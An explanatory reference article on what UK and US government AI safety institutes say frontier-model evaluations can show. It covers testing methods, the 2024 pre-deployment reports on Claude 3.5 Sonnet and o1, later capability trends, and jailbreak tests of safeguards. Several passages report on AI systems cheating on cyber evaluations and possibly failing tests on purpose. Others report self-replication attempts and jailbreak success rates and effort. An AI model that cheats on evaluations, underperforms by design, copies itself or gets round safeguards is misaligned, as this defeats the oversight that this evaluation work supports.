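# What the UK and US AI safety institutes say evaluations of frontier models can show

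## The institutes and what they say an evaluation can establish

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In these tests, called evaluations, testers give a model questions, tasks or hostile prompts under controlled conditions and score the results, mostly to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, break into a computer system or cause other serious harm. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's public release, usually during a short period of access that the developer grants.

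The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The institute wrote the following year that 11 countries and the leading developers had agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety evaluations. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. By the end of that year it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

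President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Developers give the UK and US institutes access voluntarily.

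Official views on what these evaluations can show appear mostly in four documents from 2024. In July, NIST published NIST AI 600-1, guidance on the risks of generative AI that includes reasons why test results may not carry over to real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* followed around October. The two institutes then published joint reports on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November) and OpenAI's o1 (December), both with cautions about how to interpret the results. *Early lessons* is the most general of the four, covering the whole testing process from the choice of model to the terms of access. It is a blog post, and the UK institute presents it as a way to start a conversation rather than as firm recommendations.

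### Snapshot and certification

The UK institute writes that independent evaluations can provide "a snapshot of a given system's capabilities and vulnerabilities". It says the science is currently "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system, by which it means giving confident assurance that the system is safe.

An evaluation result can go out of date even if the developer does not retrain the model. The developer may connect a web search tool or offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of tasks. Outsiders may publish a better agent scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps) or a new jailbreak (an input designed to get past the model's refusals). Any of these can mean that an earlier result understates what the model can do. The UK institute would therefore like to test at intervals through a system's life, whenever a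 model passes the previous state of the art, the developer changes the product significantly, or outside research makes new abilities possible.

Evaluations are also incomplete at the time of testing, because a clean result covers only the systems and risks that were tested. In its first year, the UK institute picked systems that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the amount of computation used in training as one rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. It tested for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on users and society; autonomous action that might limit human oversight; and weak safeguards, the measures that make a system refuse or block harmful requests.

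The institute sees four uses for independent tests. They let someone with no stake in the product check a company's claims and choose which risks to check. They identify problems the developer can fix, such as a specific attack that its safeguards fail to stop. Having more teams run tests should improve the science of testing. Repeated tests also let governments track how abilities and safeguards are changing, so that they can prepare. A state body can also use its own national security expertise and information to help design tests.

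None of this requires anyone to declare a model safe. Checking a company's claims comes closest to that. An evaluator who gets a model to do what its developer said it would not do has refuted the claim, but a failed attempt shows only that the methods tried did not work in the time spent.

### From scores to risks

If a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises, whether that is cause for concern depends on who would use the model, what they could already do without it, which step of an attack used to stop them and how good the defences are. The score only counts tasks solved, so this information has to come from a risk model, which is a detailed account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The UK institute gives the example of certain coding abilities leading to help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

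In *Early lessons* the institute says that it cannot turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, and that it had only started on that modelling. This modelling is hard because the same general ability can be used for good or harm, factors outside the AI system affect the danger, and a detailed description of a path to harm often includes highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them.

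A risk model affects how a test is designed as well as how its result is interpreted. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would write, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. If the worry is hacking in general, testers need more than one kind of hacking task. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between cyber domains, so a low score in one is weak evidence of how much the model could help in another. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, testers need a harmless proxy and evidence from domain experts that it tracks the real ability, since a poor proxy would measure the wrong one.

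Capability thresholds would link evaluation results to decisions. A threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that should trigger protective action. The UK institute aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. It called a comprehensive set of such thresholds part of a "gold standard" for decisions about developing and releasing models, and noted that 27 countries and the EU had recognised a role for governments in this at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. It did not claim to have such a set. Without one, a high score is a reason to talk to the developer, and the people involved in that discussion decide what to do next.

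A threshold is also more useful if testers can see a model approaching it. On a task that every current model fails, they all score zero, however close they are to solving it. The institute's remedy is to give partial credit for incomplete solutions, or to split a hard task into smaller ones with milestones, so that scores rise before a model crosses the threshold and a sudden jump is less likely to surprise anyone.

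### The methods and their stated weaknesses

The cheapest method is the automated capability evaluation. A model answers open-ended questions or works through longer tasks, and another language model grades the answers against criteria written by domain experts. Experts also mark some answers to calibrate the grader. In a separate post on question-and-answer tests, the AI Security Institute says answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. It calls these tests its broadest and most rapid tool, but says a full assessment would always combine them with other methods. Automated evaluations don't reflect how people use models in real life, graders make mistakes, and a better prompt might have drawn out a better answer. The institute advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

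Agent evaluations are a subset of these, so the same advice applies to them. The testers put the model in a scaffold, with tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling, and give it a multi-step task. The UK institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. These challenges can test many skills at many levels of difficulty, and they are simple to score because the agent either finds the flag or does not. The institute had not settled whether to write more of these narrow tasks or to move to larger, open-ended ones that look more like real work.

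In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. They may follow a fairly well-defined scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model can get. This gives a deep and concrete sense of what the model can do, in conditions closer to natural use. It also takes a lot of expert time and covers fewer areas, and specialists usually try each scenario only once. Trying only once is a serious limit because a model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single try cannot show how often it would succeed.

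An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, for example with only an internet search. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to testing what matters in a risk model, which is whether the AI changes what a person can do. The institute relies on it to learn what level of ability is worth worrying about, and can then track that level with tests that take less effort. But uplift studies are slow and need very careful design. The tasks must be harmless but still provide evidence about harm. The institute does not consider these studies practical for every domain of concern.

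The meaning of results from cheaper, automated tests therefore depends on the more expensive methods, red teaming and uplift studies. The institute says automated results are meant to "signpost and correlate with" what those methods find. *Early lessons* does not say how strong the correlation is.

### Three tiers, and whether the first can be trusted

Because time before a release is short, the UK institute's approach was to run quick tests first and slower ones only if the quick ones found something. It described this approach as a work in progress and an ideal end state.

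| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | At the start, to spot possible concerns | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tuning by hand for the particular model, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over the previous best models in a domain of concern | 1–2 weeks |
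| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly uplift studies | After a significant jump in capability or a concerning result in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

Testing a model on all three tiers in sequence would take a month or more, so everyone involved has a reason to hope that the first tier is enough. One key open question the institute lists is how far results from one tier can stand in for those from a higher tier, and precisely where they cannot, for instance when a lower-tier test misses an ability that a higher-tier test would have found.

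The institute describes Tier 1 as having low accuracy and giving little confidence that the tests reached the model's most advanced abilities. Yet its results determine whether the better tests are run. A false alarm in Tier 1 adds a week or two of work, and Tier 2 will probably expose it. But if Tier 1 misses an ability, nothing in the scheme is certain to reveal it later. The obvious check would be to occasionally run the better tests on models that passed Tier 1.

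### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as temperature (which controls how varied the outputs are), fine-tune the model, break its safeguards, or build a scaffold that gives it tools and queries it repeatedly. The UK institute worries about both underestimating and overestimating what a model can do.

Testers who put too little effort into elicitation will underestimate a model. Users keep improving models in ways that testers did not foresee, and the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated actor could get from a model. It also said that someone might in future manipulate a system to fail particular tests. Its policy was to match the effort to the threat, using more specialised elicitation where the concern was a determined, well-resourced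 attacker.

Testers make the opposite error when they tune prompts on the test tasks. If they try fifty prompts on a set of tasks and report the best prompt's score on those same tasks, part of the score comes from picking a prompt that happened to suit them. The institute follows the standard machine learning precaution of using separate sets of tasks for development and the final test.

Uneven testing effort also distorts comparisons. The institute compares every result with a baseline, which is the score of humans or of other models. If testers spend a week on the new model and an afternoon on the old one, the gap between the two scores partly reflects the difference in testing time. For human baselines, testers also have to choose how expert the participants are, how long they get, whether they have internet access, and whether they are paid to do well.

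Preregistration is one defence against hasty or flattering analysis. Before it receives a model, the UK institute writes down and reviews the background and risk models, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring, the general plan for elicitation and the form of the headline claims. It also drafts the report. Much of the motive is practical, since work finished beforehand does not use up the testing period. The final prompts, tool setup and settings are not preregistered, because the team can only work them out with the model in hand. This part of the process leaves the most room for judgement and is the least constrained by the written plan, so the institute has to rely there on keeping development tasks separate from test tasks.

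### What the testers need from the developer

Most of these methods depend on what the developer provides. The UK institute asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version it plans to release. It also asks to be able to switch other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model. If a model declines to explain a dangerous procedure, a tester who has only the public version cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. If it is withholding the knowledge, a later jailbreak could expose it. With both versions, the tester can measure the model's abilities separately from its protections.

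The institute also asks for regular technical discussions, including of the company's own test results, with the people at the company who know the model best. It wants guarantees that the company will not log the tests, so that the tasks stay secret. It also asks for enough time to complete the tiers, run quality checks, and tell the developer the results before release. It was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it did not yet know how to define "similar enough".

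### Certification and outside audits in late 2026

The US institute has gained more access to companies' models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the number of companies with such agreements to five. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These terms are close to what the UK institute had asked for in 2024. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that the US institute had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

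Those priorities are narrower than safety in general. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's first change of name in June 2025, he said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Because this programme measures particular dangers, good results on all of them would not certify that a model is safe overall.

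Much of the American work, meanwhile, is no longer visible to outsiders. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the text, the metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the US institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear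 that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money.

The UK's AI Security Institute does not publish everything either. It says its results often contain sensitive material, which is a fair reason, but it means that people outside government and the companies have to take many of those results on trust.

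The nearest thing to an outside check on whole companies is a voluntary accord that six developers signed with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to set up an internal team to oversee the safety of their models and engage an outside auditor to do the same, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day they are to announce a process for internal controls, partly to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

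Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dates are also in an odd order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. An auditor hired by the company is not quite independent in the sense of *Early lessons*, which attributes part of an outside evaluator's value to its freedom to choose which risks to test. The December commitments also set no risk or capability thresholds, although the UK institute had said that evaluators and developers needed a shared standard for these and for what a developer must do on reaching one.

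## Capability tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on o1 in December 2024. They begin both reports by warning readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release", as they put it in the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They call their findings preliminary and partial, and say that anyone assessing the size or likelihood of a risk would also have to consider factors that the tests did not cover. Both reports set several models side by side, but the institutes say this does not give a reliable comparison of capabilities.

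### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. They had access to the models for a limited time. Staff first tried their prompts and software on separate development tasks, read the output by hand and made adjustments before the full run. With o1, some faults remained in the full run, so staff returned to the development tasks, reduced them and ran the full set again.

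Most of the tests ran the model as an agent. A program called a scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command for a Linux terminal. The scaffold executes the command in an isolated environment, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits a solution or reaches the turn limit, which was 100 messages on the US institute's hacking tests.

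The main measure for the hacking tasks is Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure makes sense when a user can easily check whether an attempt worked and keep trying if it didn't. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt.

The comparison models were GPT-4o, o1-preview and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the upgraded Sonnet added for the o1 tests. All were public by the time of the reports, so they helped show whether the new model could do anything that people could not get elsewhere. The comparison was not quite even, because in the Sonnet test staff had tuned the agents particularly for the two Sonnet models. The institutes consider this tuning cautious when the concern is that a new model is much more capable than the old ones, but they accept that it can produce arbitrary differences, especially small ones.

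### Main results

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 40 tasks, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber suite, "technical non-expert" tasks, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber suite, "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
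| UK software engineering tasks, Pass@1 | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks, Pass@1 | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Where a cell has two figures, the report gives one in its summary and the other in its detailed results.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. Cybench lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each challenge. In the December tests, no model solved any of the 16 challenges whose fastest human time was more than 75 minutes.

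The UK institute's cyber suite had 47 tasks, 32 private and 15 from a public competition. Experts rated the difficulty of each. In November, 29 tasks were at the "technical non-expert" level, which describes someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and 14 were at the "apprentice" level, which describes someone with one to three years of professional security experience. o1 did better than every comparison model on Cybench but worse than Sonnet on the UK institute's non-expert tasks, so it is hard to tell from these two suites which model was better at hacking.

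MLAgentBench tests whether an agent can improve a machine learning model's quality or speed. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. Sonnet scored higher than the older models in November, though the difference was not statistically significant, and o1 matched the best of them in December.

The US institute tested both models' biology skills on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research tasks with a baseline from PhD-level experts. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them on reading tables and did worse on reading figures, on laboratory protocols and on molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). In the main results, o1 matched the experts only on reading tables. The UK institute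 also ran biology tests on both models but withheld its findings.

### How much a ten-point lead is worth

Each score comes with a standard error, which estimates how much the average might have differed with other tasks of the same kind. The o1 report lists the Cybench results task by task, so readers can check how reliable o1's ten-point lead is. The calculation below is original to this reference.

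o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, with a standard error of 8.0 points. The best comparison models, Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14 each, with a standard error of 7.6. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 8.0² + 7.6², or about 11 points. The gap would then be smaller than its own standard error.

The two models' scores are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. A better comparison averages the difference between them on each task. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, so the difference is 1 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining 36. The average difference is 0.10, and its standard error is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 / 39, or about 5 percentage points. o1's lead is therefore twice its standard error, which by the usual rule of thumb would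 make it statistically significant.

But that rule works badly when the comparison depends on only four tasks. If the two models were equally able, each task on which they differed would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight by chance (2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, a two-sided sign test). Three of the four are cryptography tasks that no other model solved, and o1 solved one of those in only one of ten attempts. If its true success rate on that task is 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so a rerun could easily have cut the lead to three tasks.

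Some of the published differences are even smaller. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short public summary released in November, reports that Sonnet scored 36% on apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. There were 14 tasks, so Sonnet solved five and the other model solved four. The summary does caution that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

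### The same model with a different set-up

US AISI and UK AISI point out that the error bars also do not reflect how the results might change with a different agent design. The institutes tested Sonnet twice, first as the subject of the November report and then as a comparison model for o1, which provides some direct evidence of how much the set-up matters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's MLAgentBench score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December. Between the two rounds, the US institute raised the number of attempts from 5 to 10 and the message limit from 60 to 100, but cut the limit on tool time from ten hours per attempt to two. The tighter time limit may have caused the fall. The December results list only eight tasks, although the text says nine, but a missing task doesn't explain the lower score, because Sonnet averaged 58% on the same eight in November. So the change of protocol, perhaps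 along with chance, moved the unchanged model's score by eight points, nearly as much as its nine-point lead in the November summary.

On the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, Sonnet's score, by contrast, rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. It is unclear whether o1 matched Sonnet or scored lower, because the o1 report gives o1's score as 46% in its summary but as 36% of 13 tasks in its results section. Pass@10 counts whole tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. Five out of 14 does, so the lower figure may be based on a different number of tasks.

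The tested version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but said that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests. The test most likely to have been affected is "Bugged Tools", a set of tasks in which the agent has to use external tools, notice when one is faulty and give a correct answer anyway. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. Yet o1 beat o1-preview at all three levels of GAIA, a set of assistant-style questions that need web browsing and reasoning. o1's low score on Bugged Tools therefore seems more likely to reflect its own trouble using tools than a much weaker ability to spot faulty ones. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study by AISI, the UK institute, found similar problems in tests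 of other models. The 6,390 transcripts it examined included refusals and tool faults that a pass rate alone would record as failures.

On the 33 biology questions about cloning, o1 scored below the human experts when it answered each question once, but matched them when the US institute took its most frequent answer from 20 tries. This method required no change to the model, and anyone with an account could use it. Because of the cost, the institute did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions.

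When the US institute changed 200 of the sequence questions from multiple choice to free response, o1 and most other models generally scored lower, presumably because they could no longer eliminate wrong options. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA length of 379.

### What the tests left out

The UK institute divides hacking into nine domains and did not test Sonnet in three of them: social engineering, malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. Its skill scale runs from no skill to a well-resourced nation state. Most of the tasks were at the non-expert and apprentice levels, with a few at practitioner level, only two at expert level and none at the two nation-state levels. The institute says automated tests at nation-state level are inherently difficult to build because the real operations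 are so sophisticated and costly. US AISI and UK AISI note that the published biology tests covered practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons.

Both institutes spent far less on each task than hiring a human to do it would have cost. They used simple agents, and the UK institute tried only one agent design for its cyber tests. It says that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time available.

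Most of these limits, including time pressure, faults and low spending, can hide an ability the model has but rarely make it appear to have one it lacks. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low ability. The untested domains and levels have no scores, and a suite with two expert-level tasks could not have revealed much expert-level skill even if the model had it.

The low scores still have some value, because a badly chosen prompt is not a good explanation for at least three of the failures. The UK institute took three hard tasks that Sonnet had failed and had a person help it, either by giving hints or by stepping in when it got stuck. On one task, Sonnet failed to write a working exploit even after receiving the correct strategy and skeleton code. On another, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. The third task required it to exploit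 three vulnerabilities. It consistently found two, but did not get past the main one even with hints.

Contamination can instead make a score overstate a model's ability. Cybench, LAB-Bench, MLAgentBench and part of the UK institute's suite are public, so their solutions may have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a solution can complete the task without having the skill it tests. If it fails despite having seen the solution, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. The UK institute found that Sonnet did slightly worse on private cyber tasks than on public ones. It says this could be consistent with contamination, but there were few tasks, the two groups differed in other ways, and the people grading difficulty knew which tasks were public. It took the comparison as some evidence that contamination did not explain its broad conclusions.

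Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, the UK institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Results since 2024

Models have improved a great deal since these two reports. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pools two years of the UK institute's tests without naming the models. The best models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from under 9% in late 2023. (These are single-attempt success rates, so they aren't comparable with the Pass@10 scores above, which run higher.) In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level cyber task. On software tasks that take a human expert over an hour, success rates rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, success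 rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

The report also includes biology and chemistry results of the kind the institute withheld in 2024. Models first beat the institute's PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and had since exceeded it by up to 60%, a score of about 61% compared with the experts' 38%. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts on advice for failed laboratory experiments, but they still could not design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, from start to finish.

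AISI says these figures may still understate the models' full capabilities, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always tailor the scaffold to them. When it worked intensively on one model's scaffold for two weeks, that model's score on AISI's cyber development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model scored 73% on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had completed that simulation in three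 of ten attempts.

The May analysis estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. How far above is hard to estimate, because the suite of separate cyber tasks had only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once the institute removed its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the cap, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. The suite is now largely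 too easy for these models, and the cap is partly there to keep scores low enough to calculate one.

The token cap has a large effect on the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May, so the higher figure probably involves some extrapolation. The larger budget also makes the measured trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. No model finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million tokens. AISI now tests at several budgets and treats a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the test stopped. Both 2024 reports acknowledged the weakness that this paper quantifies.

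The suite has grown since 2024 but still has few tasks at the highest difficulty level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports 96 tasks. The institute uses a subset of 70 for comparisons over time, of which eight are at expert level. This subset is still enough to rank weaker models. On it and the network simulations, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.

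High scores from the strongest models now need careful interpretation because the simulated networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. Mythos Preview's results therefore show that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but AISI says it cannot be sure whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one. AISI is building simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response to find out.

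## Tests of safeguards and of how models behave under test

The capability tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 measured what the models could do when they complied with requests. In a safeguard test, the testers act as hostile users and try to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a search that finds none shows only that the attacks the testers had time to try didn't work. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and they share what they find. When a search succeeds, the time it took is only an upper limit on the time needed to break the safeguard. If an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, there may be a quicker one that the expert missed, and anyone who copies the finished attack needs almost no time.

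### Jailbreaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet

For the November 2024 report, the UK institute tried to get the upgraded Sonnet to answer harmful requests from HarmBench, which is public, and from a private set on criminal activity that it had written in consultation with the Home Office. Its main attack was a prompt it had developed against the previous Sonnet, using a publicly known technique. It did not tune any attack on the upgraded model. The table shows how many requests each version complied with, according to US AISI and UK AISI.

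| Attack | Requests | Attempts | Previous Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main attack | HarmBench | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Main attack | Criminal activity | 1 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second attack | HarmBench | 1 | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Second attack | HarmBench | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third attack (exploratory) | A different set | 20 | 53% | 19% |

These figures don't show whether the upgrade made the safeguards stronger. An attack tuned on one model tends to work less well on another, so the fall from 98.7% to 77.8% may be due more to that than to stronger safeguards. The second attack worked better on the upgraded model and the third worked worse.

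With five attempts per request, the main attack got the upgraded model to comply at least once with 97.8% of the HarmBench requests and 85.3% of the criminal activity ones. If the model had the same 28.2% chance of refusing each criminal activity request on every attempt, it would have refused fewer than one in 500 of them all five times. It refused about 15% all five times, so it must have been much more likely to refuse some requests than others.

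Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which makes its compliance less worrying. To check for this, the UK institute applied the main attack to GPQA, a set of difficult but harmless science questions. The upgraded model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

The institute also tested Sonnet as an agent on AgentHarm, its set of malicious multi-step tasks built with the company Gray Swan AI. A simple attack raised the harm score, which measures how successfully the agent carries out the tasks, from 5.8% to 70.6%. The tasks are easier than real ones because their tools are simulated.

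The US institute used HarmBench requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. An automated grader rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers got a 1, but under each of four attacks, at least half got a 4 or 5. One of the four was the UK institute's main attack, so the two institutes' results are not fully independent.

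### How far to trust the graders

The first version of the US institute's grader often gave full marks to answers that staff did not find very helpful. Staff then scored 50 answers by hand and adjusted the grader until its scores were closer to theirs. They tested the final grader on the same 50 answers, so its agreement with staff would probably be lower on new ones. Even so, it matched their scores exactly on only 32 of the 50. Staff scored the answers without a fixed rubric, and the institutes describe those scores as intuitive assessments.

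Most of the disagreements were by a single point. The headline result depends more on whether the grader can tell a 4 or 5 from a lower score, which can be worked out from the published grid of scores. The grader gave a 4 or 5 to 25 of the 50 answers. Staff also gave 21 of those a 4 or 5, but gave the other four a 2 or 3. If the grader overscored at the same rate in the full test, "at least half" would fall to about 42%. This correction is rough because staff had picked the 50 answers for variety, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the jump from 2% or less without an attack.

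For most combinations of model, attack and question set, UK institute staff reviewed at least 80 answers that the institute's grader had marked as compliant. They agreed with the grader more than 95% of the time, or more than 90% for the main attack on the upgraded Sonnet. Staff checked every AgentHarm result. Elsewhere they reviewed only answers marked as compliant, so they could find false alarms but not compliant answers that the grader had missed.

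Neither institute's grader had correct answers to compare against on the harmful questions, so confident but wrong instructions could get a high score.

### What the institutes concluded

The UK institute concluded that Sonnet's safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious queries. It said this was consistent with earlier research on other public systems.

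Both institutes declined to draw conclusions about the system's overall risk, because many requests that look harmful also have legitimate purposes and many ways to prevent misuse lie outside the AI system. They also did not try to settle which requests a model should refuse, since developers and jurisdictions differ on that. They chose requests that appear malicious and that models generally refuse unless someone jailbreaks them.

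The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, took a much harsher view. It cited the safeguard failures alongside Sonnet's strong results on DNA and protein sequences, and argued that such failures would lead to a recall in any other industry. But products are normally recalled for failing to meet a standard, and the institutes had set none. They also had not tested whether a jailbroken Sonnet could help anyone make a biological weapon. The group's warning that users would probably find more ways around the safeguards had better support, because the institutes had said the same.

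The December 2024 report on o1 contains no safeguard tests. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked its full mitigations, so its refusals would have been poor evidence of how the public version would respond.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

The US institute said future tests should better account for the time and information needed to build a jailbreak, which would help show who could build one. By December 2025 the UK institute was publishing such figures. It had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that got answers to biological misuse requests. For a model released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The success rates were similar, at 98% and 89%.

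That progress was uneven. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for another kind of request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak. Anyone who downloads such a model can disable its extra safeguards, and the developer cannot patch it afterwards.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

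Expert hours are an imperfect measure of safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but automation could reduce the human work required. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though fine-tuning might undo it.

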